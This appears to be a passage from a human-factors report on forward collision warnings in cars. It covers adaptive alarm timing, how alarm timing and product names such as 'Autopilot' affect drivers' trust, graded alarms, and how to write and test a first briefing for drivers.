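A system that has no information about the driver has to assume a compromise reaction time. Smith and colleagues point out that distracted drivers often take more than three seconds to brake for an unexpected event in a simulator, while attentive drivers on a test track have taken less than one. An assumption of 1.5 seconds is too short for the distracted drivers and needlessly long for the attentive ones.

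SAVE-IT used a camera to judge whether the driver's head was facing the road, and adjusted the assumed reaction time accordingly. In the simulator, the adaptive system assumed a distracted driver would take three seconds to react instead of one, so the alarm came two seconds earlier. Distracted drivers then braked 2.3 seconds after the car ahead did, compared with 3.1 seconds with the ordinary timing, a gain of only 0.8 seconds. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, drivers released the accelerator 0.75 seconds sooner when warnings came 1.2 seconds earlier, a larger gain for each second of earlier warning.

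The adaptive system in the SAVE-IT road test assumed that attentive drivers would react in only 0.5 seconds, which prevented most of their alarms. Fourteen people drove a total of 1,698 miles with the adaptive system and an ordinary one. The adaptive system gave 22 alarms per 1,000 miles, about 70% fewer than the ordinary system's 75. Ten drivers preferred the adaptive system, three preferred the ordinary one and one had no clear preference. These results are encouraging, but the ordinary system was easy to improve on, since a system with fixed timing in the larger American road test gave only 14 alarms per 1,000 miles of ordinary driving. The SAVE-IT drivers also rated the two systems about equally for safety, and the trip was far too short to show any effect on crashes.

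The main risk is that the system misclassifies the driver. With these settings and both cars at 80 km/h, the stopping-distance formula gives a warning distance of 66.7 metres for a distracted driver and 11.1 metres for an attentive one. If the camera detects a face pointing forwards while the driver is looking at a phone behind the steering wheel, her alarm comes 2.5 seconds later than it should. It also comes one second later than it would with a fixed assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so the adaptive system is worse for her than the ordinary one.

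A camera pointed at a driver's head can't detect whether her mind is wandering. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Reyes and Lee in which a listening and speaking task delayed drivers' responses by up to 0.6 seconds when there were clues that the car ahead was about to brake. In a study of 100 instrumented cars, 11 of 15 crashes into the vehicle ahead involved a driver who had looked away, but two seemed to involve a driver who was daydreaming. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest delaying or softening the alarm for a driver who looks attentive, rather than removing it. For instance, the system could show a light without a sound. This also lets her see that the system has detected the car ahead. If the system suppresses the alarm altogether, she can't tell whether silence means that the road is clear or that the camera has classified her as attentive.

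Jones and Hansman propose using two alarms, so that the system doesn't have to judge whether the driver is paying attention. A quiet early alert warns of a possible crash, and a louder late one signals that the driver must act at once. Their participants drove a simulator with no alarm, with only a late alarm, and with two systems that added an early visual alert. They avoided hazards more effectively with an early alert that also marked the hazard's location than with no early alert. Drivers with early alerts also tended to respond sooner and more consistently. The drawback is that there are many early alerts, and drivers will tolerate them only if they are unobtrusive and easy to understand.

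Designers could also adapt the timing to a driver's age or driving style, but the case for doing so is weaker. If an older driver needed an extra 0.3 seconds to react (an invented figure), the warning distance at 80 km/h would grow by 6.7 metres. But age is a poor predictor of how fast a particular person reacts, and whether she is looking at the road probably matters more. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a warning can do much for someone who is watching the road but reacts slowly because of age, since she still has to confirm the threat before braking. Lee and colleagues tested no drivers over 55, so their experiments can't resolve this question.

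Adapting to driving style is harder still. A system could learn how closely each driver usually follows and how hard she usually brakes, and stop warning her about situations that are normal for her. A driver who habitually follows at 0.8 seconds would like this, but she has only 0.8 seconds to start braking if the car ahead stops as hard as she can. The system would give her the latest warning even though she needs the earliest. It would be safer to use driving style only to make warnings earlier, as for someone who brakes gently. AIDE, a European research project, tried adapting warnings to drivers' preferences, the grip of the road and the driver's state, with mixed results for most of these. Smith and colleagues think this may be because its basic system was so sensitive, giving about 70 alarms an hour when it combined collision and lane warnings.

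### Timing in official tests

Official tests also contain assumptions about the driver, and carmakers have a strong reason to design for those assumptions. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) is the current test protocol of a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. To test a warning, the laboratory drives the car towards a stationary dummy car or motorcycle. A robot waits 1.2 seconds after the warning and then brakes at about 4 m/s², much more gently than in Jones and Hansman's example. At 60 km/h, the car travels 20 metres before the robot brakes and another 35 before it stops. For this braking alone to prevent a collision, the warning has to come about 55 metres from the dummy, at a time to collision of 3.3 seconds.

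For a pedestrian or cyclist travelling along the road ahead, Euro NCAP instead requires the warning at a time to collision of at least 1.7 seconds, which is much less demanding. A driver who took 1.2 seconds to react and braked at 4 m/s² would avoid the collision only if she was closing at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) or less. At higher speeds she would have to brake harder, steer or rely on automatic braking. Carmakers may warn earlier than the requirement.

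Track tests made up mostly of real hazards favour systems that warn early, because they include few situations in which a warning would be unnecessary. Euro NCAP partly corrects for this. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test that starts at 40 km/h or faster, the manufacturer has to submit evidence that the system rarely reacts to false hazards on real roads, and Euro NCAP may check this with tests in which the system should not react.

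Euro NCAP's 2026 rules also reward adaptive timing, giving the highest ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes and head and adjust the sensitivity of their assistance systems to the driver's state. For an attentive driver, the carmaker may delay the warning, and in some of the harder test situations may leave it out. If the camera fails or the driver switches it off, the timing must return to normal in less than a second. This limits the harm from a blocked lens, but not from a camera that misreads the driver's state without signalling a fault.

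Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the warning or automatic braking to come at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. The earlier timing must begin within a second of the driver looking away, and after a short glance it must last until she has watched the road for at least another second. The protocol also gives separate points for detecting drivers who look away by moving only their eyes, which a camera limited to head position would miss.

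A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 4.4 metres in 200 milliseconds. In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, distracted drivers took 0.28 seconds longer than undistracted drivers to respond to the warning, so the 200-millisecond minimum would make up for most of that delay. But the minimum is far smaller than the 2.5-second difference in SAVE-IT, and a carmaker that only meets Euro NCAP's requirement will give little extra help to a driver who needs three seconds to look up and brake.

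## How the timing of a warning changes drivers' trust

A driver can feel that an alarm came late even when it left her enough time to stop. Genya Abe and John Richardson studied this in driving simulator experiments at Loughborough University in England, published between 2004 and 2006. Abe had already run the Japanese experiment in which false and missed alarms changed how people braked. In the new experiments, he and Richardson mainly varied how early the alarm sounded.

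### Early, middle and late alarms

*The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms in imminent collisions. Drivers responded soonest to the early alarm and trusted the late one least. Their trust depended largely on when the alarm sounded relative to when they released the accelerator, and they trusted it less if they had already started to brake.

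Abe's doctoral thesis, *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (2005), reports five studies, the first three on timing. Early alarms made drivers release the accelerator sooner and therefore brake sooner. Warnings worked the same way in Lee and colleagues' Iowa simulator. With a middle timing, drivers braked more consistently than with no alarm, but a late alarm could delay braking when drivers were following at a long headway.

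Surprisingly, an alarm can make drivers brake later. A plausible reason is that a driver with a long gap ahead has time to wait. If she has learned that an alarm will sound when she needs to brake, she may wait for it instead of judging the moment for herself, as the undistracted drivers with Lees and Lee's perfectly accurate system seem to have done.

Abe and Richardson (2005), in *The influence of alarm timing on braking response and driver trust*, tested early alarms, late alarms and no alarm at 30 mph, with the car ahead braking either hard or gently. When it braked hard, drivers braked sooner and more consistently with the early alarm than with the late one. Drivers trusted the early alarm more in both cases, even though it was unlikely to improve their braking when the car ahead braked gently.

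### Promptness matters more than better braking

Drivers' trust in the warnings also diverged from their benefit at higher speeds. Abe and Richardson (2005), in *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, tested drivers at 40, 60 and 70 mph, with a headway of either 1.7 or 2.2 seconds. The gap to the car ahead therefore ranged from about 30 to 69 metres.

The alarm helped more in some driving conditions than in others, but how promptly it sounded affected trust ratings more than any improvement in braking did. Drivers considered an alarm late if they had already begun to brake when it sounded. Abe and Richardson conclude that drivers typically expect the alarm before they brake, and trust it substantially less when it comes afterwards.

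This is understandable, because a driver can easily tell whether the alarm sounded before or after she moved her foot, but not how late she would have braked without it. Researchers can estimate that only by comparing drives with and without an alarm.

Whether a collision warning sounds before the driver brakes is a poor test of its timing, because the system is mainly for moments when she isn't looking at the road. An alarm that sounds just after she brakes might have come early enough if she had been looking at her phone. Most drivers watch the road most of the time, so much of what they learn about the alarm's timing comes from moments when they least need it.

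The finding also suggests that higher trust is not necessarily a sign of a better system. Lee and See argue that trust should match a system's capability. If an earlier alarm raises trust without improving braking, it brings trust closer to capability only for drivers who previously trusted the system too little.

### One alarm, two drivers

The stopping-distance rule shows how the same alarm can seem prompt to one driver and late to another. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, the one in front brakes as hard as the designer assumed, and the driver behind has barely begun to slow. As in the earlier example at 80 km/h, the alarm then leaves her the assumed reaction time, RT, in which to brake. With a headway of h seconds, it therefore sounds t seconds after the car ahead starts braking, where

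t = h − RT

With an assumed reaction time of 1.0 second, as in Abe's Japanese experiment, the alarm sounds 0.7 seconds after the car ahead starts braking at a headway of 1.7 seconds, and 1.2 seconds after at a headway of 2.2 seconds. Here are two drivers with invented response times, both at the longer headway:

| Seconds after the car ahead starts braking | Quick driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
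| Releases the accelerator | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Starts to brake | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Alarm sounds | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Latest moment to start braking | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both drivers hear the alarm one second before the last moment at which they could start braking and still avoid a collision. The quick driver started braking 0.2 seconds before the alarm, so she will probably think it late. The slow driver starts braking 0.9 seconds after it, and it may well have helped him avoid a collision.

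If the quick driver now shortens her headway to 1.7 seconds, the alarm sounds 0.3 seconds before she brakes. It seems prompt although nobody has changed its setting, and she is less safe than before.

The alarm sounds later when the car ahead brakes gently. At 30 mph and a headway of 1.7 seconds, it sounds about 1.7 seconds after the car ahead starts braking at 2 m/s², compared with 0.7 seconds at the assumed 5.88 m/s². An attentive driver then has an extra second to brake before the alarm. This may help explain why drivers with late alarms in the low-speed experiment tended to brake before the alarm sounded.

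### Drivers who preferred a later alarm

Some later experiments seem to contradict the Loughborough results. Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, tested 45 drivers in a simulator at Leeds as part of the AIDE project. Each drove once with no warning, once with an ordinary warning and once with one adapted to the driver. Both warnings used the stopping-distance rule, with an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s² for both cars. The ordinary system used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, while the adaptive one used each driver's own average from six practice events. The group mean was 0.97 seconds, so for most drivers the adaptive warning came later than the ordinary one.

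Drivers thought both alarms came too early, but the adaptive one came closer to the ideal time. On a scale that ran two points either side of ideal, they rated the ordinary alarm 0.78 points from ideal and the adaptive one 0.23 (p < 0.001). The signs of these ratings don't match the paper's description of its scale, so "too early" is based on the paper's text. That reading is consistent with the drivers' complaint that the ordinary system also warned too often. People who scored high on sensation seeking, a taste for intense and risky experiences, tended to trust the adaptive system more than the ordinary one, while low scorers trusted the two about equally.

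The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Jamson and colleagues told people to follow the car ahead as closely as they felt comfortable, as if they were in a great hurry. A driver following steadily at a headway of 1.2 seconds would set off the ordinary alarm even if nobody braked, because that headway is shorter than the assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The adaptive system would stay silent if the driver's own reaction time was 0.97 seconds.

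An early setting at Leeds could trigger alarms when there was no reason to brake, whereas Abe and Richardson's early alarms gave more notice of an imminent collision. Both results fit the idea that drivers compare an alarm with when they would act themselves, and rate it lower if it comes later than that or if they wouldn't have acted at all.

The later alarm may have been less safe. At the end of each drive, a parked car unexpectedly pulled out, and the shortest headway that followed averaged 1.11 seconds with no system, 1.66 with the ordinary system and 1.45 with the adaptive one. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, but 45 drivers are too few to rule out a real loss of safety. Jamson and colleagues also divided the drivers in three ways and compared them on many ratings, so a few of the weaker differences in trust could be due to chance.

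Guillen and Gohl also tested early and late warnings, for a cyclist crossing the road. *Numerical Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking System for Rear-End Collisions* cites their study as showing that drivers were more willing to accept the later warning, which came at a time to collision of 1.7 seconds instead of 2.6. The evidence for this is weak because the analysis included only 31 drivers, the groups' ratings of the system did not differ significantly, and drivers typically judged the later warning too late. Guillen and Gohl had also told everyone to brake only after the warning, so no driver could experience an alarm that sounded after braking had begun, which is what lowered trust at Loughborough.

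Guillen and Gohl also misreport Abe and Richardson's headways of 1.7 and 2.2 seconds as times to collision, and say that trust was higher at 1.7. That would mean the Loughborough drivers trusted later warnings more, the reverse of what Abe and Richardson concluded. If trust was in fact higher at the shorter headway, a simple explanation is that, by the formula above, an alarm with the same settings sounds half a second sooner at that headway.

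Drivers judge a warning by whether they needed help, as well as by its timing. *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) reports four simulator studies, which found that a driver's sense of needing help depends on how hazardous the situation seems in retrospect. A conventional system predicts a collision from physical measurements, but the driver also considers what she and other road users intend to do. If she is about to change lanes, she may not brake at all, and then the alarm seems unnecessary whenever it sounds.

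Early warning settings produce more unnecessary alarms. Kaß found that drivers accepted these alarms less than useful ones, but their overall acceptance of the system didn't fall. Their responses did weaken as they met more unnecessary alarms, which a designer who looked only at acceptance ratings would miss.

### When the alarm is false or missing

Early alarms lead drivers to trust the system, which is a drawback when it fails. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) exposed drivers to false and missed alarms after they had experienced either early or late alarms. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false alarm, and they responded late to a critical situation when the alarm was missing. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm, and a missed alarm made no difference to them.

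In Meyer's terms, early alarms had encouraged both compliance and reliance on silence, while late alarms had encouraged little of either. This fits the drivers' experience. Early alarms had regularly sounded before drivers needed to brake, so they could reasonably take silence to mean that they didn't need to brake yet. Drivers with late alarms had often braked in response to what they saw rather than to the alarm, and they kept doing so when the alarm failed.

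That doesn't make late alarms safer overall. A missed alarm probably made no difference to these drivers because the alarm had barely been helping them.

Drivers with higher trust also tended to brake later, as in Abe's earlier experiment in Japan. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) reports a similar result for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one ahead. When the system failed, the drivers who crashed had significantly higher trust scores than those who didn't, and all but one of them braked later.

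But the researchers added up each driver's trust over the dangerous event. Someone who hadn't yet noticed the failure would have kept trusting the system, so a high trust score could be a result of missing the danger as well as a cause of it. Abe's Japanese experiment is better on this point because its trust ratings came from trials before any alarm had failed.

Abe, Itoh and Yamamura (2009), in *Effects of different alarm timings for forward collision warning system*, looked for a timing that would reduce dependence. They compared an alarm timed to each driver's ordinary braking with an earlier alarm timed by the stopping-distance rule, using the same settings for everyone. Drivers braked sooner with the earlier alarm, whether or not the situation was very critical. However, a missed alarm seemed to affect their braking less with the individual timing.

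This supports the 2006 result, but not independently, because Abe took part in both experiments and both used a simulator. The 2009 experiment also suggests that how much a missed alarm damages trust may depend on the timing of alarms and on how many missed alarms the driver has already had.

### Is the extra dependence worth it?

A designer who wants drivers to trust the alarm has a reason to warn early, but one who worries about missed alarms has a reason to warn late. Much depends on how often the system misses a danger. Lee and colleagues' distracted drivers avoided a collision in 91.2% of events with an early warning, 77.5% with a late one and 54.5% with none. Suppose that drivers used to late alarms still avoid 54.5% of the collisions for which the alarm fails to sound. As the worst case for early alarms, suppose that drivers used to them avoid none. If the system signals a proportion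 H of dangers, early timing prevents more collisions when

0.912 × H > 0.775 × H + 0.545 × (1 − H)

which means when H is above about 0.80. If early alarms only halved drivers' ability to avoid unsignalled collisions, the limit would be about 0.67. A system that catches nine dangers in ten should therefore warn early, even on the most pessimistic assumption about dependence.

This calculation could be too favourable to early alarms because it accounts for how dangers end but not how many occur, and drivers who trust the system may look away from the road more often. With a 90% hit rate and the worst-case assumption, 17.9% of dangers end in a collision with early alarms and 24.8% with late ones. If early alarms caused drivers to face about 38% more dangers, the advantage would disappear.

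Missed alarms may also happen several times in a row, for example when snow blocks the sensor, and a driver used to early alarms would then be worse off. A system that detects a blocked sensor and tells the driver is therefore especially valuable when the alarms are early.

Annoyance matters too, because drivers may switch off an alarm that annoys them. Jamson and colleagues cite an American road test in which drivers recognised the safety benefits of the warning, yet a third would have turned it off if they could. If an early setting brings many unnecessary alarms, drivers could switch it off and lose the benefit of the collisions it would have prevented. This makes the middle timing in the 2004 experiment attractive, since Abe and Richardson thought that it too could improve braking.

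### From the simulator to the road

Drivers in simulators come to expect emergencies. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (Aust, Engström and Viström, 2013) found that the effect of a warning on response times depended strongly on repeated exposure and headway. The Leeds experiment is consistent with this. The systems did not significantly change braking times in the six events per drive that drivers had come to expect (p = 0.067), but they had a clear effect when the parked car pulled out (p < 0.001).

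Drivers' expectations could also distort the results on trust. A driver who is waiting for the car ahead to brake will brake sooner, so the alarm is more likely to sound after she has started braking. Repeated emergencies therefore probably make drivers trust a late alarm less than they would on an ordinary journey, when it might sound while they were looking away.

Experiments built around imminent collisions favour early alarms, as track tests do. According to Kaß, about half of the alarms from conventional systems in ordinary driving are unnecessary, so a driver's trust in an early alarm might rise less on the road than it did at Loughborough, or even fall.

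In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues (2023) analysed the driving of 38 people, about half of them without a licence, who used a simulator for about six hours over six weeks. The car they followed sped up and slowed down smoothly between 50 and 80 km/h, with no staged emergencies. For 18 of them, an alarm sounded whenever the time to collision fell below 3.5 seconds. These drivers averaged 2.5 such near-collisions, compared with 7.05 for the drivers without an alarm.

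When a near-collision did occur, though, the drivers with the alarm took longer to brake. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that early alarms speed up braking, because the two groups were not responding to the same events. The drivers with the alarm appear to have kept a larger safety margin, possibly to avoid setting it off, so the few near-collisions they still had may have been different from the other group's. Navarro and colleagues recorded driving and eye movements but not trust, so their experiment can't show whether the trust drivers gain from early alarms would last for six weeks.

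None of these later experiments directly repeats Abe and Richardson's comparisons, and the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effects than for their size. The finding that drivers judge an alarm by whether it sounds when they expect it to suggests that a designer could try changing the expectation instead of the timing. A driver who knows that the alarm is mainly for moments when she isn't looking has little reason to distrust it for sounding just after she has braked.

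## Telling people what the system can and cannot do

Drivers form expectations of a collision warning before they first hear it, from its name, the adverts, the salesman and perhaps the manual. A designer can correct those expectations at that stage with a few sentences, which costs far less than improving a radar. Experiments suggest that a good description helps, but also that some explanations lead people to trust a system more than they should.

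### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In a driving simulator study published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested how initial descriptions of adaptive cruise control affect drivers. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives the details. Three matched groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the system: a correct one, one that left out the problems drivers would meet, and one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks, using the same system.

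Trust rose steadily among drivers with the correct description. It also rose among those who had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. Among drivers with the incomplete description, trust kept falling.

The drivers also did a visual search task on a screen, and Beggiato used their pace on it to judge how much trouble they expected. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers with the incomplete description did so only after the system had failed once.

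All three groups drove with the same system, so its failures alone can't explain why only one group lost trust. A likely reason is that people learn less from a failure they expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working collision warning misses 40% of dangers in heavy rain and a defective one misses 60%. A driver thinks there is a 5% chance that hers is defective. If she knows how rain affects the warning, one miss in a downpour raises that chance to only 7%. If she thinks a working one misses just 5% of dangers in any weather, the same miss raises it to 39%.

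The driver who knew about the rain was probably also watching the road more closely, so the miss did her less harm. The other driver may start to wonder what else the manual left out. Guo and Yang's tally can't represent these differences because it weights every failure equally, whether or not the user expected it.

Beggiato found that drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced, and were less wary of them by the second drive. Forgetting a problem does no harm if the system doesn't have it, but a driver who has never experienced a problem can't tell whether it is nonexistent or just rare. If low sun blinds her car's camera twice a year, she may well have forgotten the warning by the time this happens.

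In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 new users of adaptive cruise control (ACC) in real traffic. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km, and again they tended to forget limits they hadn't experienced. There was no group without the manual, so the study can't show how much the manual helped. Trust in a collision warning should take much longer to settle, because ACC works continuously, whereas at one alarm per 100 miles a driver would hear about one collision warning in 185 km.

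Beggiato concludes that giving people more information is better in the long run, since even needless cautions lowered trust only at first. The experiment doesn't really support that, because the descriptions it compared differed in accuracy, not in length. He also recommends reminding drivers of the system's limits from time to time on the car's display. The results support this more directly, because drivers forgot some of those limits.

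### An explanation can raise trust too far

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted.

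This seems to conflict with the cruise control experiment, where information about limits only helped drivers. The results probably differ because the drivers could do more with the information. A driver who knows that cruise control works poorly in a particular situation can recognise that situation and take over. Knowing why a system makes errors makes each one look excusable to a student, but she still doesn't know how often they happen and may not be able to spot which answers are wrong.

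A designer can check an explanation by testing whether it helps users predict when the system will fail. If it doesn't, but they trust the system more anyway, the explanation has probably made their calibration worse.

### Giving people a figure

There are several ways to tell people how often a system is right, and some help much more than others. Using the example of an airport scanner, Du and colleagues gave 60 people different figures for an imperfect threat detector. Those told its predictive values, or its overall rate of correct answers, relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than those told its hit rate and how often it was correctly silent.

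That makes sense, because a hit rate is of little use to someone who doesn't know the base rate. For the collision warning in the earlier example, "detects 99% of dangers" is true but misleading. A driver can make better use of "about 1 alarm in 11 means real danger". That figure still needs an instruction with it, or she may decide that such an alarm isn't worth braking for, even though it is, given the consequences assumed in that example. The figure is also only an average across different roads.

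People who know how a system errs don't necessarily act on that knowledge. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study seem to have shown this when they checked a gauge they could safely have ignored.

People can see a figure for a system's reliability and still not know what their own job is. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) cites Tinga and colleagues' comparison of two car displays. The display showing how reliably the automation was coping was easier to understand, but the one showing the driver's tasks gave people a clearer idea of what they were allowed to do.

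### What people infer from a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The survey asked each driver about two of five product names, chosen at random, and gave no other information about the systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

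Because the survey assigned names at random, it is good evidence that a name alone changes what people expect. It is weaker evidence about owners, who have also seen the adverts and used the car. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In that survey, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

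The worst result came from Super Cruise, whose name had misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the telephone survey. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so these percentages can't isolate the effect of any one factor. But a name probably matters less to an owner than what the car lets her do every day.

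Plain names don't solve the problem either. Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026), in *What Does It Mean?*, surveyed 2,186 people in the UK for the Department for Transport. More than half wrongly described what Lane Keeping Assist does, though its name is very literal. Most people knew they couldn't sleep or watch television with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on, but were less sure about taking their hands off the wheel. The name "Full Self-Driving" caused more confusion about sleeping, phones and television than "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" did, so the extra word may help a little.

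Tesla had added that word during a dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which accused the company in November 2023 of misleading advertising. MotorBiscuit quotes the judge's view that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. Smith (2025) argues in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* that regulators and developers, including Tesla, agree that "self-driving" properly refers only to systems that don't need this attention.

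In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading. The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

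Tesla has sued to reverse the California DMV's ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February 2026 that calls the "false advertiser" label baseless (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). In a separate case in October, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers pursue class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Neither case measures whether drivers understand the system better under its new name.

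Czupi and Shi showed 37 employees of a German road research institute videos of displays for seven driving systems. One group saw meaningful names, such as "Assisted Mode", and for most systems a short reminder of the driver's role, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names in the style of real products, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% in the second. However, the groups didn't differ significantly on which activities were allowed (53% and 44%), and mistakes about this are the most likely to hurt somebody. Because the names and reminders were tested together, the study can't separate their effects.

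### Alarms with more than one level

The information described so far is general advice to the driver. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, instead indicates how strong the evidence is each time it sounds. Confidence scores in AI tools work on the same principle.

The collision warning from the earlier example shows what there is to gain. It used one tone for every alarm, and 99 of its 1,099 alarms per million encounters were real. Suppose the designer keeps that threshold for a weak alarm, and adds a strong alarm for evidence at least 100 times likelier in danger than in safety:

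| | Danger | No danger | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 97 | 186 | 34% |
| Weak alarm | 2 | 814 | 0.2% |
| Silence | 1 | 998,900 | 0.0001% |

The sensor is the same as before. The 9% for the single tone was an average of two very different situations that the driver could not tell apart.

If the harms are the same as before, she should brake for the strong alarm but not for the weak one alone, which falls below the 1% limit. The weak alarm can still justify a look at the road. Suppose a look does 0.05 units of harm, a twentieth as much as needless braking, and reveals warning signs in 80% of real dangers and 4% of safe situations. If she looks after a weak alarm and brakes only when she sees such signs, the total harm is about 400 units, compared with about 500 for a single strict alarm and about 1,100 for braking at every alarm.

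This works only if she treats the two levels differently. If she ignores the weak alarm, she is back to the single strict alarm, and if she brakes hard for both, she is back to 1,100 units. Because only two of the 816 weak alarms signal real danger, she is likely to learn to ignore them, and she may start ignoring the strong ones too.

Experiments on likelihood alarms have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the early ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found in 1988 that when people were also doing a difficult tracking task, a likelihood alarm improved their performance on the task it supported but not their tracking. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that likelihood information made people more accurate in a visual search, but their participants had no other task. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiment, pilots did no better overall with three alert levels than with two.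 This may be because only about half of the middle-level alerts signalled real conflicts, so pilots still had to work out for themselves whether there was one.

A middle level should help most when it calls for a different action from the other levels. Swets and colleagues suggested several thresholds for this reason. There is less reason to expect a benefit if people have to check the raw data anyway.

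### Signals that rise with the risk

Some engineers want to replace warning levels with a signal that grows with the danger. *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, by Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues, tested four versions at Honda with 17 people in a simulator. A red panel grew brighter, road noise grew louder, the seatbelt tightened, or pulses in the seat came faster. Each was added to an ordinary warning, an amber light that flashed when the time to collision fell below 1.8 seconds.

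The drivers were busy with a touchscreen and following 30 metres behind another car at 72 km/h when that car braked at 0.4 g. Compared with the ordinary warning alone, they braked 1.33 seconds earlier with the red panel, 1.23 with the seatbelt, 1.18 with the seat and 0.67 with the road noise.

Those gains are large, but most of them may have come from starting the warning earlier rather than from making it gradual. At a steady speed, the ordinary warning would flash about 2.5 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, leaving 1.4 seconds before impact. The continuous signals were set to start much earlier. A fair test would compare them with a single alarm that sounds just as early, but the experiment didn't include one.

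Only the red panel scored above neutral for both usefulness and satisfaction in this scenario. In a second scenario, the drivers imagined being late for a flight, and the car ahead slowed only gently. None of the signals both clearly improved safety and received good ratings in that scenario. Matsuoka and colleagues report that the pulsing seat made the drivers who followed most closely keep a longer headway, but the result (t(8) = 2.17) is significant only on a one-sided test.

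The seat pulsed slowly even when there was no danger, so a driver could notice if the system had stopped working. Designers could copy this feature in other warnings.

Cars usually show a status symbol on the dashboard instead of explaining the system's limits, and people often misread it. In the second study that IIHS described in 2019, 80 people watched videos of a Mercedes display, half of them after a short lesson on its icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't detected a car ahead because that car was still out of range. The lesson helped people notice when lane centring was inactive, but they often still couldn't say why.

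### Writing and testing a first briefing

For the collision warning in the example, a first briefing might read as follows (the figures and limits are invented):

> This alarm is for moments when you aren't watching the road. If it sounds, brake. About 1 alarm in 11 means real danger, and you can't tell in advance which one. It may sound just after you have started to brake, and that isn't a fault. It can miss vehicles in heavy rain or low sun, so don't rely on it in those conditions.

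The sentence about braking is there because drivers expect an alarm to come before they brake and trust it less when it doesn't. To write and test a briefing like this one:

1. Say what the alarm is for and what to do when it sounds, before anything about how it works.
2. Give the predictive value as a count of alarms, and leave the hit rate for the technical documents.
3. List the limits that a driver can recognise from her seat, with the most dangerous first. "Reduced sensor performance" isn't one she can recognise.
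4. Read the product's name and adverts next to the briefing. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) makes the point that material has to be balanced as well as accurate.
5. Test it on people who have never used the system, and ask about situations. "Do you understand the system?" is nearly useless. In the UK survey, drivers who had used a feature generally thought they understood it, but did much worse on detailed questions.
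6. Include some situations that the system handles well. Somebody who answers "it might fail" every time has learned to distrust it, not what its limits are.
7. Compare the results with those of people who read a different version or none, and watch some of each group drive. The useful sign is whether they put the other task down *before* the system reaches a limit.
8. Test the same people again later. The study in AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) tested new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and at six months. Any limit that people have forgotten by then belongs in a reminder on the car's display, preferably when it starts to rain.

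## Measuring whether trust matches performance

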